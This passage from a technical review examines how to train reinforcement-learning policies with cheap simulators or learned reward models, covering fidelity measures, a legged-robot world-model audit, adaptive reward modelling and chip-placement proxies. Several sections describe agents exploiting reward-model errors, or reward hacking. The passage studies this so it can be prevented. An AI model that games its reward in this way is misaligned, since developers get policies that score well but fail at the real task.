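Developers who train language models on human feedback already use a related penalty, but it compares action probabilities instead of occupancies. Small differences in actions can add up over a long episode. A car that steers slightly to the left at every step takes nearly the same actions as before, yet ends up off the road. Laidlaw and colleagues compared both kinds of penalty in traffic control, pandemic response, blood-sugar regulation and language-model training. The occupancy penalty gave a higher true return in all four. In some environments, they struggled to find a strength for the action penalty that prevented hacking but still allowed a worthwhile improvement over the base policy. Penalties based on the χ² divergence were also less sensitive to the chosen strength than those based on the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence.

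This kind of limit rules out any policy that is much better than the base policy but behaves very differently. It also requires a decent base policy. In the VizDoom experiment, the data came from a random policy, so a policy kept close to it would have played badly.

Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the reward is wrong but the dynamics are right, so the occupancy they measure is the true one. If a cheap simulator's dynamics are also wrong, it gives the wrong occupancy, and a policy that appears to stay close to the base policy may drift far from it in the expensive simulator. Measuring the true drift requires rollouts there.

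## Which measures of fidelity predict a good policy?

Developers need to choose among cheap simulators before training and to check whether changes to a simulator helped. The direct test is to train a policy in each version and run it in the expensive simulator, but this is slow and uses up episodes in the expensive simulator. Developers usually measure fidelity instead, which is how closely the cheap simulator matches the expensive one. Fidelity has several definitions, and a simulator can do well on one and badly on another.

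### What a simulator can match

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, order four criteria from strongest to weakest.

The strongest compares whole trajectories. Let P^π be the probability distribution over the first H states and actions when policy π runs in the expensive simulator, and P̂^π the same for the cheap one. With D as any measure of distance between distributions, the criterion is that the worst case over all policies should be small:

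$$\sup_{\pi}\; D\big(P^{\pi},\,\hat P^{\pi}\big)$$

This formula doesn't include a reward, so if the distance is zero, every policy earns the same return over those H steps in both simulators under any reward function. Dann and colleagues associate this criterion with digital twins and consider it unattainable for large or continuous state spaces.

The second criterion compares single transitions in the places that policies visit:

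$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\Big[D\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big]$$

Here μ is the occupancy of the policies of interest, so an error in a state that none of them visits does not affect the measure. Developers train most world models on a similar measure, but μ is usually the distribution of whatever data they have.

The third criterion requires only that |J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ ε for every policy π in some class. The cheap simulator may get the dynamics wrong as long as its returns for those policies are accurate to within ε.

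The weakest measure requires only that the best achievable return be the same in both simulators, which doesn't help in choosing a policy. Suppose one button gives a reward of 10 and another gives 2, and the cheap simulator swaps the rewards. The best return is 10 in both simulators, but the policy that is optimal in the cheap simulator gets 2 in the expensive one.

Each criterion implies the next, provided that μ covers the policies in question, but the simulation lemma shows how a small error per transition can grow into a large error in value. For the third criterion, agreement in value on every deterministic policy does not guarantee agreement on randomised ones. Dann and colleagues claim that it does, but their proof wrongly assumes that occupancy changes linearly with the action probabilities. Suppose that button A gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while button B gives no reward.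 Pressing B leaves the agent where it was in the expensive simulator but ends the episode in the cheap one. Always pressing A is worth 1 and always pressing B is worth 0 in both simulators. But with γ = 0.9, a policy that presses either button with equal probability is worth about 0.91 in the expensive simulator, where it can try again after pressing B, and only 0.5 in the cheap one. Algorithms such as PPO train randomised policies, so a check on deterministic policies could miss errors that affect training.

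### Why predicting more can help less

Dann and colleagues imagine an environment with a television playing static in the background, and a simulator that reproduces everything exactly except the static. This simulator is poor by the trajectory criterion because it omits the noise, but it is perfect by the value criterion because the static doesn't affect the rewards or the consequences of any action.

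The static does harm when the simulator has limited capacity. Developers usually fit a world model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the recorded transitions most probable. This objective gives no special weight to the parts of a transition that affect the return, so a small network may fit the static at their expense. Dann and colleagues sketch a proof that in some environments the maximum-likelihood model has a far larger worst-case error in policy value than a model chosen to minimise that error.

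*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives an example in which fitting a model to more details leads to a worse choice. An agent must choose between two programs, which succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3. Its model has one adjustable number per program, which must serve as the predicted probability of success and of each of ten other yes-or-no details of the run. Those details each occur with probability 0.1 for the first program and 0.9 for the second. The maximum-likelihood fit is the average of the eleven probabilities, about 0.16 for the first program and 0.85 for the second, so the agent picks the worse program every time. The same model fitted to success alone would pick the better one.

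Prediction error can also be a misleading measure of fidelity. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives two examples. In the first, two actions reach a goal with nearly equal probability, and an arbitrarily small error in the model reverses their ranking, though choosing the wrong one barely lowers the chance of reaching the goal. In the second, the model is as wrong as possible about one transition, but its value for every policy is exact because nothing after that transition affects the reward.

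As a practical compromise, Dann and colleagues recommend measuring one-step error, weighted by the occupancy of relevant policies and by each error's effect on value. In one experiment, they trained a pendulum model that concentrated on regions where the dynamics change sharply. Its average error was higher than that of a standard maximum-likelihood model (0.076 against 0.055), but its error in those regions was less than half as large (0.081 against 0.178). But in their four other environments, the same method reduced both errors.

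### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact definition of a simulator that is right about everything that affects value. It uses the Bellman operator. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, this operator computes the expected immediate reward plus the discounted v of the next state:

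$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\big]$$

The cheap simulator has its own operator, T̂_π, which uses r̂ and P̂. The two simulators are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if T_π v = T̂_π v for every policy π and function v in those sets.

Let v_π(s) be the expected return of π from state s in the expensive simulator. It is the only function that T_π leaves unchanged. If the simulators are value equivalent for π and v_π, then T̂_π also leaves v_π unchanged, so π has the same value in both. The simulators may still produce different next states, because replacing one next state with another that has the same v_π does not change the value of π.

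Value equivalence becomes stricter as the sets of policies and functions grow. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities contain 360 free numbers. Grimm and colleagues' bound implies that agreement on 4 linearly independent policies and 5 linearly independent functions leaves at most 200 free. With the same policies and 10 such functions, only the true dynamics satisfy the definition.

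Value equivalence is hard to use in training because nobody knows in advance which policies and functions the simulator must be equivalent for. A simulator that is value equivalent for today's policy may be wrong about the policy that emerges after 1,000 more updates, and that policy's value function is unknown until then. Requiring equivalence for every possible policy and function would avoid this problem but would require a perfect simulator.

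Grimm and colleagues also prove that maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when the network can represent one. They argue that value equivalence underlies the success of MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), restates the practical advantage that the model can leave out parts of the environment irrelevant to the task.

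### Objective mismatch

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the mismatch between a simulator's training objective, accurate prediction, and its purpose, producing good policies. They trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running cheetah. For each model, they measured the likelihood it assigned to test transitions and the reward earned by a controller that planned with it. Controllers tended to earn more reward when their models assigned higher likelihood to transitions from expert runs, but there was no clear trend when the test transitions covered the whole state space.

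A controller needs its model to be accurate mainly along the path it takes. Accuracy elsewhere raises the model's average score without helping the controller, while a small error on the path can hurt the controller but barely lower the score. Lambert and colleagues took a cart-and-pole model whose controller earned a reward of 176, and searched for changes to the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. Likelihood can therefore fail to distinguish a good model from a poor one, but finding the poor one took a deliberate search, and ordinary training might not produce it.

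They also tried giving more weight in training to states near an expert's path, which helped when data was scarce. But training the model only on points very close to the path made the controller worse, because the model was unreliable once the cart strayed. The method also requires an expert path, which someone training a new policy usually doesn't have.

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) note in *Mismatched No More* that an accurate model can still produce a bad policy if the agent seeks out the few states where the model is wrong, while an inaccurate model may do no harm if the agent's behavior never exposes its errors. They propose training the model and the policy on a single shared objective. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) review the field and classify the many remedies proposed by then in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

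### Ranking policies

If the aim is to choose among finished policies, a simulator only has to rank them in the same order as the accurate simulator. A rank correlation measures how well it does this, from −1 for the reverse order to +1 for the same order. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks instead of scores. Kendall's version is the share of policy pairs that the two simulators order the same way minus the share they order oppositely, so it counts value inversions directly.

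In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, Ariq and Ahmad (2026) trained 45 policies on each of two simulated tasks, a running cheetah and a walking figure. They ranked the policies in a world model and compared that ranking with the one from real episodes. Kendall's correlation between the two rankings was 0.962 for the cheetah and 0.800 for the walker, so the world model put about 2% and 10% of each task's 990 policy pairs in the wrong order, respectively.

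A simulator can rank policies well even if its values are off, because errors that two policies share cancel out. If e(π) is the simulator's error in the value of policy π, its error in the difference between the values of π and π′ is e(π) − e(π′). For walker policies saved at different points of the same training run, this error was about a tenth of the two policies' separate errors combined, compared with about two thirds on the cheetah.

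Two further results show why a high rank correlation is not enough. When Ariq and Ahmad enlarged the pool of walker policies from 8 to 32, the normalised loss from picking the policy the world model ranked highest rose from 0.047 to 0.083. A larger pool gives more chances to select a policy whose return the model overestimates. On the cheetah, the loss was tiny throughout and fell as the pool grew. They then trained ten policies per task for another 500 gradient steps inside the world model. Real returns dropped by an average of 22 on the cheetah, where the original policies' returns had ranged from 40 to 116, and by 29 on the walker, where they had ranged from 24 to 171. Predicted returns did not rise on average either, so the usual warning sign of model exploitation, a rising score in the world model, was absent.

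Rank correlation also depends on how much the candidate policies differ. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports a perfect Spearman correlation for eight robot policies, but their success rates ranged from 29% to 85%, and policies are easier to rank when their success rates are far apart. The paper therefore also reports the average gap between predicted and reference success rates, which was 2.8 percentage points. *Beckmann World Models* (2026) also recommends reporting absolute error alongside correlation, after a comparison in which one simulator's average error was a third of another's.

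### An audit of a walking robot's simulator

Unlike the experiments above, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) trained policies from scratch in many simulators and then compared the fidelity measures with the results. It did this for the Robotic World Model, a neural network that simulates ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The network takes the last 32 states and joint commands and predicts the next state, which consists of 45 numbers such as joint angles, speeds and torques. It makes 50 predictions per simulated second, and policy training runs it for 100 steps, or two seconds, at a time. A later version has five output heads and subtracts their disagreement from the reward, just as MOPO penalises model uncertainty.

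Singh rebuilt the network from the papers and the released code, and began training only after the rebuild's outputs, losses and gradients exactly matched those of the released code. The comparison also showed that the released evaluation code fed each joint command to the network one step late, which raised the measured one-step error by 55%.

Once the rebuild was verified, Singh trained 101 simulators and found that their accuracy depended heavily on how many steps ahead it was measured. Some had learned to predict each step from the true previous state, and others to predict eight steps from their own output. The first kind had about 10% less error one step ahead, but twice as much at 100 steps and five times as much at 368, because their training had never exposed them to their own mistakes. Removing 30% of a network's weights also did more damage at longer range. One step ahead, the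 network kept 90% of its advantage over a forecast of no change, but at 100 steps it kept only 39%.

Across 57 of the trained simulators, one-step error had a rank correlation of −0.50 with 100-step error, so simulators that were more accurate one step ahead tended to be less accurate over the length of a training rollout. Eight-step error predicted 100-step error much better, with a correlation of +0.84 in a pool of 97 simulators that also included compressed copies.

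The disagreement among the five heads ranked predictions well by their error but greatly understated the error's size. On the released model at 100 steps, it had a rank correlation of +0.90 with the actual error. But when Singh treated the disagreement as a standard deviation, only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. This is mainly because each head shares 89% of its parameters with the others, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and because the code averages their predictions at every step and feeds the average back to all of them, which prevents their disagreement from accumulating as the error does. Covering 68% of outcomes would require multiplying the disagreement by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100 steps. An uncertainty penalty with a single strength λ can correct for a constant factor but not for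 one that grows along the rollout. The disagreement may be even less accurate than these figures suggest, since the released model may have trained on the episodes that Singh used to test it.

### From simulators to walking policies

To test policies, Singh built a separate model of the robot in MuJoCo, a physics engine, and tuned the model's friction and three other constants to match recorded motion. This model stood in for the expensive simulator. To check the model, Singh ran the developers' walking policy in it, and the policy fell in 1 of 80 episodes.

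Singh then trained policies inside 33 simulators: the released model, eight compressed copies of it, 18 fine-tuned copies of it, four rebuilds trained on the released recording, and two models trained from scratch on new physics data. Each policy normally received 500 updates in 4,096 parallel copies of its simulator, with no access to the MuJoCo model.

How to score walking turned out to matter. Singh first used the return from the training code, and two simulators whose policies simply stood still came third and fourth out of nine. Singh therefore introduced a walking score, which gives each time step the value

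$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v-c\rVert^2+(\omega-c_\omega)^2}{0.25}\right)$$

where v and ω are the robot's velocity and turning rate, and c and c_ω are the commanded ones. Following the command exactly earns 1, and moving at the wrong speed by half a metre per second earns 0.37. Every step after a fall earns zero. Averaged over 96 episodes of 20 seconds, the developers' policy scored 0.942 and standing still scored 0.069.

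Among the first nine simulators, prediction error would have been a good guide to which ones gave policies that walked. The released model and its two most lightly compressed copies had the lowest errors, and only these three gave walking policies. Even those policies were unfinished and fell in roughly 30% to 45% of episodes.

The rebuilt simulators did much worse. In a pilot, policies trained in three of them had simulated returns between 3.8 and 5.1 but fell in every episode of the physics test. A policy trained in the released model had a simulated return of 2.1 but fell in only 10% of episodes.

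Part of the explanation is that the released recording is 200 seconds of steady trotting with no falls, so a network trained on it has no examples of a fall to learn from. In the three rebuilds from the pilot, at most 0.2% of simulated episodes ended in a fall, so the policies lost almost no reward by moving in ways that would topple a real robot. A fourth rebuild, which had five heads, made the opposite error and predicted a fall in every simulated episode by about step 17. One policy trained in it stood still, and another fell in every episode of the physics test.

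The missing falls are probably not the whole explanation. The failed policies reached states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than the developers' policy did, and only 12.8% of the walking commands used in training were close to one in the recording. The released model also failed to predict any of the eight falls of its own policy that Singh checked, but it still produced policies that walked.

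Singh tried to fix the data by generating 6 million transitions in the MuJoCo model, about a quarter of them from earlier policies, many of which fell often. Simulators trained on these transitions still produced no walking policies. In one, the heads' predictions differed so much that the resulting penalty outweighed any reward for walking, and the policy learned to end the episode immediately. Singh attributes part of this failure to a poor choice of scaling and too few updates when training the simulators, so it is unclear whether data with falls would otherwise have been enough. In *ProWorld* (2026), which evaluates robot manipulation policies in a video world model, including failures in the training data slightly raised the Spearman correlation with real success rates, from 0.91 to 0.94.

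### Better predictions, worse policies

In the last experiment, Singh fine-tuned the released model, the only simulator that had worked, on data from the MuJoCo robot. Singh saved copies after a few steps or a few hundred, and trained two or three policies in each. A copy counted as failing if at least two of its policies scored below 0.15.

| Learning rate | Fine-tuning steps | Copies tested | Copies that failed |
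|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Original | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Original | 80 | 4 | 4 |
| One tenth | 80 | 2 | 0 |
| One tenth | 160 | 2 | 2 |
| One tenth | 320 | 2 | 2 |

All 18 copies predicted the MuJoCo robot's motion better than the released model did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them failed. Choosing the three copies with the lowest eight-step error would have selected three that failed. Their walking scores averaged about 0.06, compared with 0.60 for the best three copies.

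Some of the damage was visible at longer horizons, since only 2 of the 18 copies were more accurate than the released model at 100 steps. Choosing by 368-step error would have lost just 0.07. But across the 18 copies and the released model, the rank correlation between accuracy at 100 steps and walking score was only +0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to +0.65.

Singh's walk test predicted policy quality better than prediction error did. Prediction error is measured open-loop, by replaying recorded commands regardless of what the simulator does. The walk test is closed-loop, running the developers' trusted policy inside the simulator so that the policy reacts to every predicted state. It records how well the policy follows its commands and how much the heads disagree. Across the 19 simulators, the rank correlation with the walking score of newly trained policies was +0.84 for the heads'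 disagreement and +0.79 for the trusted policy's tracking reward. The reported differences imply a correlation of about −0.4 for 8-step accuracy.

The walk test may have succeeded partly because of the choice of simulators. All 19 derive from the released model, and fine-tuning moves them away from it by different amounts. If that distance both destabilizes the trusted policy and makes training new policies less effective, the walk test would rank these simulators well but could not be used to assess a simulator of different origin. Singh raises this possibility, and also points out that any other check would look good compared with 8-step error, which ranked the simulators partly backwards. The tracking reward differed between simulators by only a few percentage points.

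Singh does not claim to know why better short-range predictions would go with worse policies. One suggestion is that training penalises disagreement between the heads, so walking is penalised more in a simulator where the heads disagree more during walking. That would explain why disagreement was the best predictor. It would also mean that some of these simulators failed because of the penalty, and that their dynamics may have been good enough. Singh has not yet tested this by retraining the policies with a rescaled penalty.

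The audit's main planned questions were whether two other checks would work better than prediction error, and Singh committed to testing them before training the policies. One check measures how quickly two nearly identical rollouts drift apart, and the other measures whether predicted joint angles change in line with predicted joint speeds. The audit settled neither question with its 19 simulators, and the walk test's result comes from secondary tests. The search for the point of failure also concentrated the tested copies around it, which makes the intervals too narrow. No other group has repeated the work, and no policy ran on a physical robot. The audit covers one gait on flat ground, in a physics model that Singh built.

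Despite these limits, the 18 fine-tuned copies clearly show that a simulator with lower short-range error isn't always better for training, though they don't show how often this is the case.

### Where accuracy does predict returns

Other recent results are more favourable to prediction accuracy. *ε-WM* (2026) compared eleven models, all using the same planner, on a task in which a simulated robot's joints fail. Models with lower multi-step error tended to earn higher returns, with a Spearman correlation of 0.75. In *Token-World* (2026), a model with better open-loop predictions than an earlier one was also better at evaluating policies. The Pearson correlation between its evaluations and reference outcomes was 0.794, compared with 0.583 for the earlier model. However, the two models differ in more than accuracy, and the result concerns evaluating policies rather than training them. Ariq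 and Ahmad found that policies could be evaluated even in simulators that were bad for training them.

*Dyna-Think* (2025) reports a weaker link for language-model agents, a correlation of at least 0.32 between the accuracy of an agent's predictions on a task and its success on that task. This is modest evidence that better predictions cause better actions, because the same network both predicts and acts, and some tasks are easier than others.

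These results are compatible with Singh's. Accuracy seems most informative when the simulators differ widely and the test covers the horizon at which they will run. Singh's data fit this pattern, since adding the eight compressed copies, some badly damaged, raised the correlation between 100-step accuracy and walking from +0.16 to +0.47. Accuracy is least informative among close variants of a simulator that is already good, which are what a developer compares when deciding whether to keep a small improvement. The type of optimiser probably also matters. A planner that starts again from the real state at every step has less opportunity to reach states where the model is wrong than a policy that trains for hundreds of updates inside the model.

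Benchmarks do little to show which measures of fidelity predict a good policy. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey, reports that world-model benchmarks score predictions open-loop and never carry out the resulting actions, so a high score measures prediction quality but not task success.

The alternative is to test trained policies directly in the reference simulator, as Singh did, but this is practical only when that simulator is fast. Each policy's walking score required 96 episodes of 1,000 steps. At 10 seconds per step, as in the illustrative budget, one score would take 11 days, and scoring all 40 policies in the fine-tuning experiment would take more than a year. Once a trusted policy exists, the walk test can screen any number of cheap simulators with almost no further use of the reference simulator. A team building its first simulator has no such policy and will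 have to use some of its reference-simulator episodes to test policies that may turn out to be bad.

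## What if the reward is the expensive part?

A program can add a fragment to a molecule or place a block on a chip in a tiny fraction of a second, and the resulting molecule or layout is known exactly. Evaluating it can take seconds or hours. In such tasks the cheap simulator's dynamics are exact, so P̂ = P, and only the reward needs a faster approximation, r̂.

*Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Reward Modeling for Expensive-to-Evaluate Systems* (Su, Zheng et al., 2025) reports how long the reward takes to compute in three tasks of this kind. In the first, an agent assembles a molecule from fragments, and a docking program takes 8.6 seconds to estimate how strongly the molecule would bind to a target protein. A million of these estimates, computed one after another, would take about 100 days. In the second, the agent chooses which people in a social network to isolate, and scoring the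 choice with repeated simulations of an epidemic takes 15.2 seconds. In the third, the agent lays out a neighbourhood, and simulating the residents' daily trips takes 10.5 seconds.

Each task also has a simplified score that takes 0.12 seconds or less to compute, but training on it can go badly. Depending on the protein, 2% to 11% of the molecules produced by MolDQN, an earlier agent that used the simplified docking score, passed a binding threshold, compared with 31% to 48% for the method of Su and colleagues. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the simplified score may explain only part of the gap. Still, the results on reward hacking showed that training on a wrong reward can fail even when the dynamics are exact.

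### AdaReMo

Su and colleagues' method, AdaReMo (adaptive reward modeling), trains a neural network to imitate the expensive score and keeps retraining it as the policy changes. The cycle has four steps:

1. The agent builds solutions, and the reward model scores each action immediately. The agent trains on these estimates with PPO.
2. Each state, action and estimate goes into a memory pool of fixed size, which drops its oldest entries first.
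3. Meanwhile, several copies of the expensive calculator take recent entries from the pool, compute their true rewards and put the results in a second pool.
4. After a set number of policy updates, the reward model trains on the second pool to reduce the squared error between its estimates and the true rewards.

Su and colleagues describe this as splitting a complicated reward function into several local ones. In practice, the local models are successive versions of one network, each accurate mainly for the solutions the policy was producing at the time. PPO helps because it limits how far each update moves the policy, so the network has a fairly small region to learn between refits.

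When the reward model's estimates are too high for some molecules, the expensive calculator eventually scores a few of them, and the next refit lowers the estimates. To see how quickly a reward model goes out of date, Su and colleagues saved versions from training iterations 100, 300 and 500. Each version's estimates were off by less than 0.8% on average for molecules from around its own iteration, but by more than 37.5% for molecules from other stages. The 0.8% figure may be too low, because the test molecules came from the same pool as the training data.

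Refitting the reward model works best at an intermediate interval. When it was refit after every iteration, the second pool held too few new scores, and training had not converged after 300 iterations. When the interval was too long, the reward model lagged behind the policy and performance fell by 5.7%.

Two additions protect the agent from a bad reward model. The agent doesn't start learning until the model has gone through several refits, and a quick simplified evaluation r_c corrects each estimate:

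$$\tilde r(s,a)=\alpha\,\hat r(s,a)+(1-\alpha)\,r_c(s,a)$$

In the epidemic task, r_c comes from simulations with 3 random seeds instead of 20. That makes it noisier than the full score, but the average number of people who stay healthy is still right, so r_c can correct an estimate that is far from the true value.

AdaReMo beat every alternative on all three proteins and both social networks:

| Task | Measure | AdaReMo | Best alternative |
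|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules for FA7 | Share passing the threshold | 0.31 ± 0.06 | 0.25 ± 0.05 |
| Molecules for PARP1 | Share passing the threshold | 0.42 ± 0.05 | 0.35 ± 0.09 |
| Molecules for 5HT1B | Share passing the threshold | 0.48 ± 0.09 | 0.41 ± 0.10 |
| Epidemic, CA-GrQc network | Healthy at the end (%) | 39.4 ± 5.7 | 36.7 ± 5.2 |
| Epidemic, SNAP network | Healthy at the end (%) | 28.2 ± 4.8 | 25.6 ± 3.1 |

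The leads are at most about as large as the variation between runs, and the molecule results come from only three random seeds. No single row is convincing, but the fact that they all point in the same direction is some reassurance. In the neighbourhood task, the average daily travel distance fell from 3.06 to 2.78, apparently compared with an earlier agent trained on simplified rewards.

Su and colleagues report a 14.6% improvement in performance and a speed-up of more than 1,000 times, but they don't show how they calculated the speed-up. The difference in scoring times could account for it, since docking takes 8.6 seconds and a small neural network takes about a millisecond. But that ratio leaves out the docking runs that continue in the background throughout training, so the total computation falls by less. In a more informative test, AdaReMo had the same training time as FREED, an agent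 that learns directly from docking scores. FREED led at first, while AdaReMo's reward model was still poor, but AdaReMo ended more than 17.6% ahead.

MBPO, the short-rollout method, did badly in the epidemic task. On the SNAP network, its policy kept 15.4% of people healthy, while a simple heuristic kept 22.3%. MBPO normally learns both the dynamics and the reward, but these tasks provide the exact dynamics, so the comparison is weak evidence about world models in general.

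### Which solutions deserve an expensive score?

AdaReMo scores whatever the policy has produced recently. Eberhard, Metni and colleagues (2024), in *Actively learning costly reward functions for reinforcement learning*, instead choose which examples to score, an approach known as active learning. In their molecule experiments, they train three reward models on an initial dataset and let the agent learn from the models' estimates. At intervals they compute the true score for the visited molecules on which the three models disagree most, add these to the dataset and retrain the models.

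Their choice of reward also limits how errors build up. Let f(s) be a quantity to minimise, such as the drag on a wing, and let the reward at each step be the reduction in f. Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f(s_{t-1})-f(s_t)\big]=f(s_0)-f(s_T)$$

The same cancellation happens when a learned model f̂ replaces f. If f̂ is never wrong by more than ε, the undiscounted return is wrong by at most 2ε, however long the episode. If a model instead estimated each step's reward separately, with an error of up to ε each time, the return could be wrong by as much as Tε over T steps. The agent can still search for a final design that f̂ rates too highly.

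This happened when Eberhard and colleagues trained a reward model for drug-likeness on about 134,000 molecules with at most nine non-hydrogen atoms, then left it unchanged. The agent could make 40 modifications per episode and soon built much larger molecules. It learned to exploit the model's errors by finding molecules with high predicted scores but poor true ones. When the researchers regularly refitted the model, the agent did about as well as one trained on the true score.

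Refitting the reward model made no difference in another experiment, where the agent started from a known molecule and could make only five changes to improve its electronic properties. This is probably because five changes couldn't take the agent far from the reward model's training data. Refitting seems to matter most when the policy moves outside that data. Which states are scored may matter less, since Eberhard and colleagues note that picking visited states at random also works well in some applications.

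Their largest saving came from a wing design task, in which the agent adjusts 30 settings that control how air is blown out of the wing's surface or sucked in. Each drag score takes two to three minutes of fluid simulation. With a fixed reward model, the agent barely improved on a uniform setting. When the model was refit during early training, both predicted and true drag fell sharply after each refit.

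| Task | Expensive scores | Cheap scores | Hours with a reward model | Hours using only expensive scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark molecule properties | 4,000 | 200,000 | 13 | 56 |
| Electronic properties | 4,000 | 25,000 | 78 | 416 |
| Wing drag | 3,000 | 9,000,000 | 165 | 450,000 |

Eberhard and colleagues report speed-ups of 50, 6.25 and 3,000 times, which are the ratios of cheap scores to expensive ones. The hours in the table also include the 12 they allow for training the reward model in each task, which reduces the speed-ups to about 4, 5 and 2,700 times. For wing drag, the time falls from 51 years to a week.

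*Multi-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning for Time-Optimal Quadrotor Re-planning* (Ryou, Wang and Karaman, 2024) trains a policy that decides how long a drone should take between consecutive waypoints. The reward depends partly on the total flight time, which is easy to compute, and partly on whether the drone can fly the plan, which is expensive to check. The paper uses three levels of fidelity for this check. A formula tests whether the required motor speeds are within limits, a flight simulation tests whether the drone stays close to its planned path, and a real flight tests the same thing. The three checks agree on slow flights but diverge on fast ones, and the fastest flyable plans are usually in the range where they diverge.

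The reward estimator predicts the probability that a plan is flyable and multiplies it by the fraction of time saved relative to a standard planner. A plan that saves 20% and has a 90% chance of being flyable scores 0.18, higher than the 0.15 for a plan that saves 30% but has only a 50% chance. The actual formula also adjusts the time saving so that the policy doesn't settle on impossibly fast plans.

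The probability comes from a multi-fidelity Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats each level's results as a learned transformation of the level below plus a correction. Many formula checks can therefore improve a prediction about real flight, and a few flights can determine the correction. AdaReMo instead combines its simplified score with the network's estimate using a single weight, α. Eberhard and colleagues use no simplified score.

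During training, the estimator selects plans with a predicted probability near 50%, whose outcomes are the least certain, and sends fewer of them to the levels that take more resources to run. This method is called multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation. The resulting policy's flights took 4.7% less time on average than the standard planner's, and up to 25% less. The policy also produced a plan in 2 milliseconds instead of several minutes.

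Choosing which plans to test by uncertainty can miss confident errors. If the estimator wrongly gives a plan a 95% chance of being flyable, the plan will rarely be tested, even though a policy can exploit that kind of overestimate. The same problem arises when three reward models share an error. In the wing task, Eberhard and colleagues instead selected designs by their reward, which is more likely to catch an overrated design that the agent favours.

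### Chip placement

Macro placement is the stage of chip design that fixes the positions of large blocks, such as memories, before other tools place the small cells and route the wires. *DiversePlace* (2026) describes it as a sequence of decisions in which the agent places one block at a time and each move has a certain result. Routing the wires to score every layout would be too slow during training, so learned placers commonly minimise half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL). For each group e of connected pins, this takes the smallest rectangle that contains them and adds its width w_e to its height h_e:

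$$\text{HPWL}=\sum_{e}\,(w_e+h_e)$$

Three connected pins at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4) contribute 3 + 4 = 7.

The finished chip also has to be fast enough. A signal that arrives too late has negative slack, and total negative slack adds up all the delays beyond the limit. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, ran layouts from six AI placers and a default placer through an open-source design flow, all the way to routed wires. These are three of the results for ariane133, a processor core with 132 macros:

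| Placer | HPWL of the macros | Total negative slack | Power | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDMP | 828,592 | −1,914 | 0.350 | 344,091 |
| OpenROAD (default) | 2,685,856 | −597 | 0.359 | 352,706 |
| MaskPlace | 4,444,289 | −245 | 0.373 | 357,322 |

AutoDMP had the best HPWL of the seven placers but the worst timing, and MaskPlace was the opposite on both measures. MaskPlace's HPWL was 5.4 times as high as AutoDMP's, but AutoDMP's total timing violation was 7.8 times as large as MaskPlace's. Wang and colleagues attribute AutoDMP's poor timing to its layout having fewer buffers, small circuits that the design tools insert to speed up signals on long wires. Having fewer buffers saved power and area but left some critical signals too slow. A designer who cared mainly about power would still choose AutoDMP.

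This is a clear value inversion for timing, but not a case of an agent learning to hack its reward. MaskPlace, the reinforcement-learning method of the two, also optimizes for short wires, so its good timing didn't come from a better objective. The ranking depends on the chip. On swerv_wrapper, another processor core, AutoDMP had the least total negative slack of the seven placers and MaskPlace had the most, so ranking those two by HPWL gave the right order. But ChiPFormer, which had the lowest macro HPWL on that chip, had the second-worst total negative slack.

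Across the benchmark, HPWL seems to have no consistent relationship with timing, positive or negative. *PPAPlace* (Chen and Han, 2026) cites a correlation of −0.08 between the HPWL of the macros and the worst negative slack. Chen and Han then looked for a better proxy within the design flow. They generated 20 layouts for each of ten circuits, ran them through every stage and compared the timing estimate at each stage with the final one.

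| Source of the score | Average rank correlation with final timing | Hours per layout |
|---|---|---|
| HPWL | −0.03 | under 0.01 |
| Timing estimate before clock wiring | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Timing estimate after clock wiring | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Timing estimate after global routing | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Final timing after detailed routing | 1 | 3.7 |

Global routing plans roughly where each wire will go. Stopping there takes about an eighteenth of the time, and the correlation was at least 0.78 on every circuit. Continuing from clock wiring to global routing takes under four more minutes and turns an unreliable score into a good one. But all 200 layouts came from one placer with different settings, so an agent trained on this score might find layouts for which the score is less reliable.

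Chen and Han also trained a neural network to predict the timing after global routing, then moved the blocks in the direction that improved the predicted timing. On five circuits outside the training set, this reduced worst negative slack by 22% and total negative slack by 51% on average, relative to a placer that follows the design's hierarchy. The network's Kendall correlation was only 0.31, so it put about a third of layout pairs in the wrong order. This suggests that a network can rank layouts with modest accuracy and still give a useful direction for improvement, which is consistent with the earlier gradient argument.

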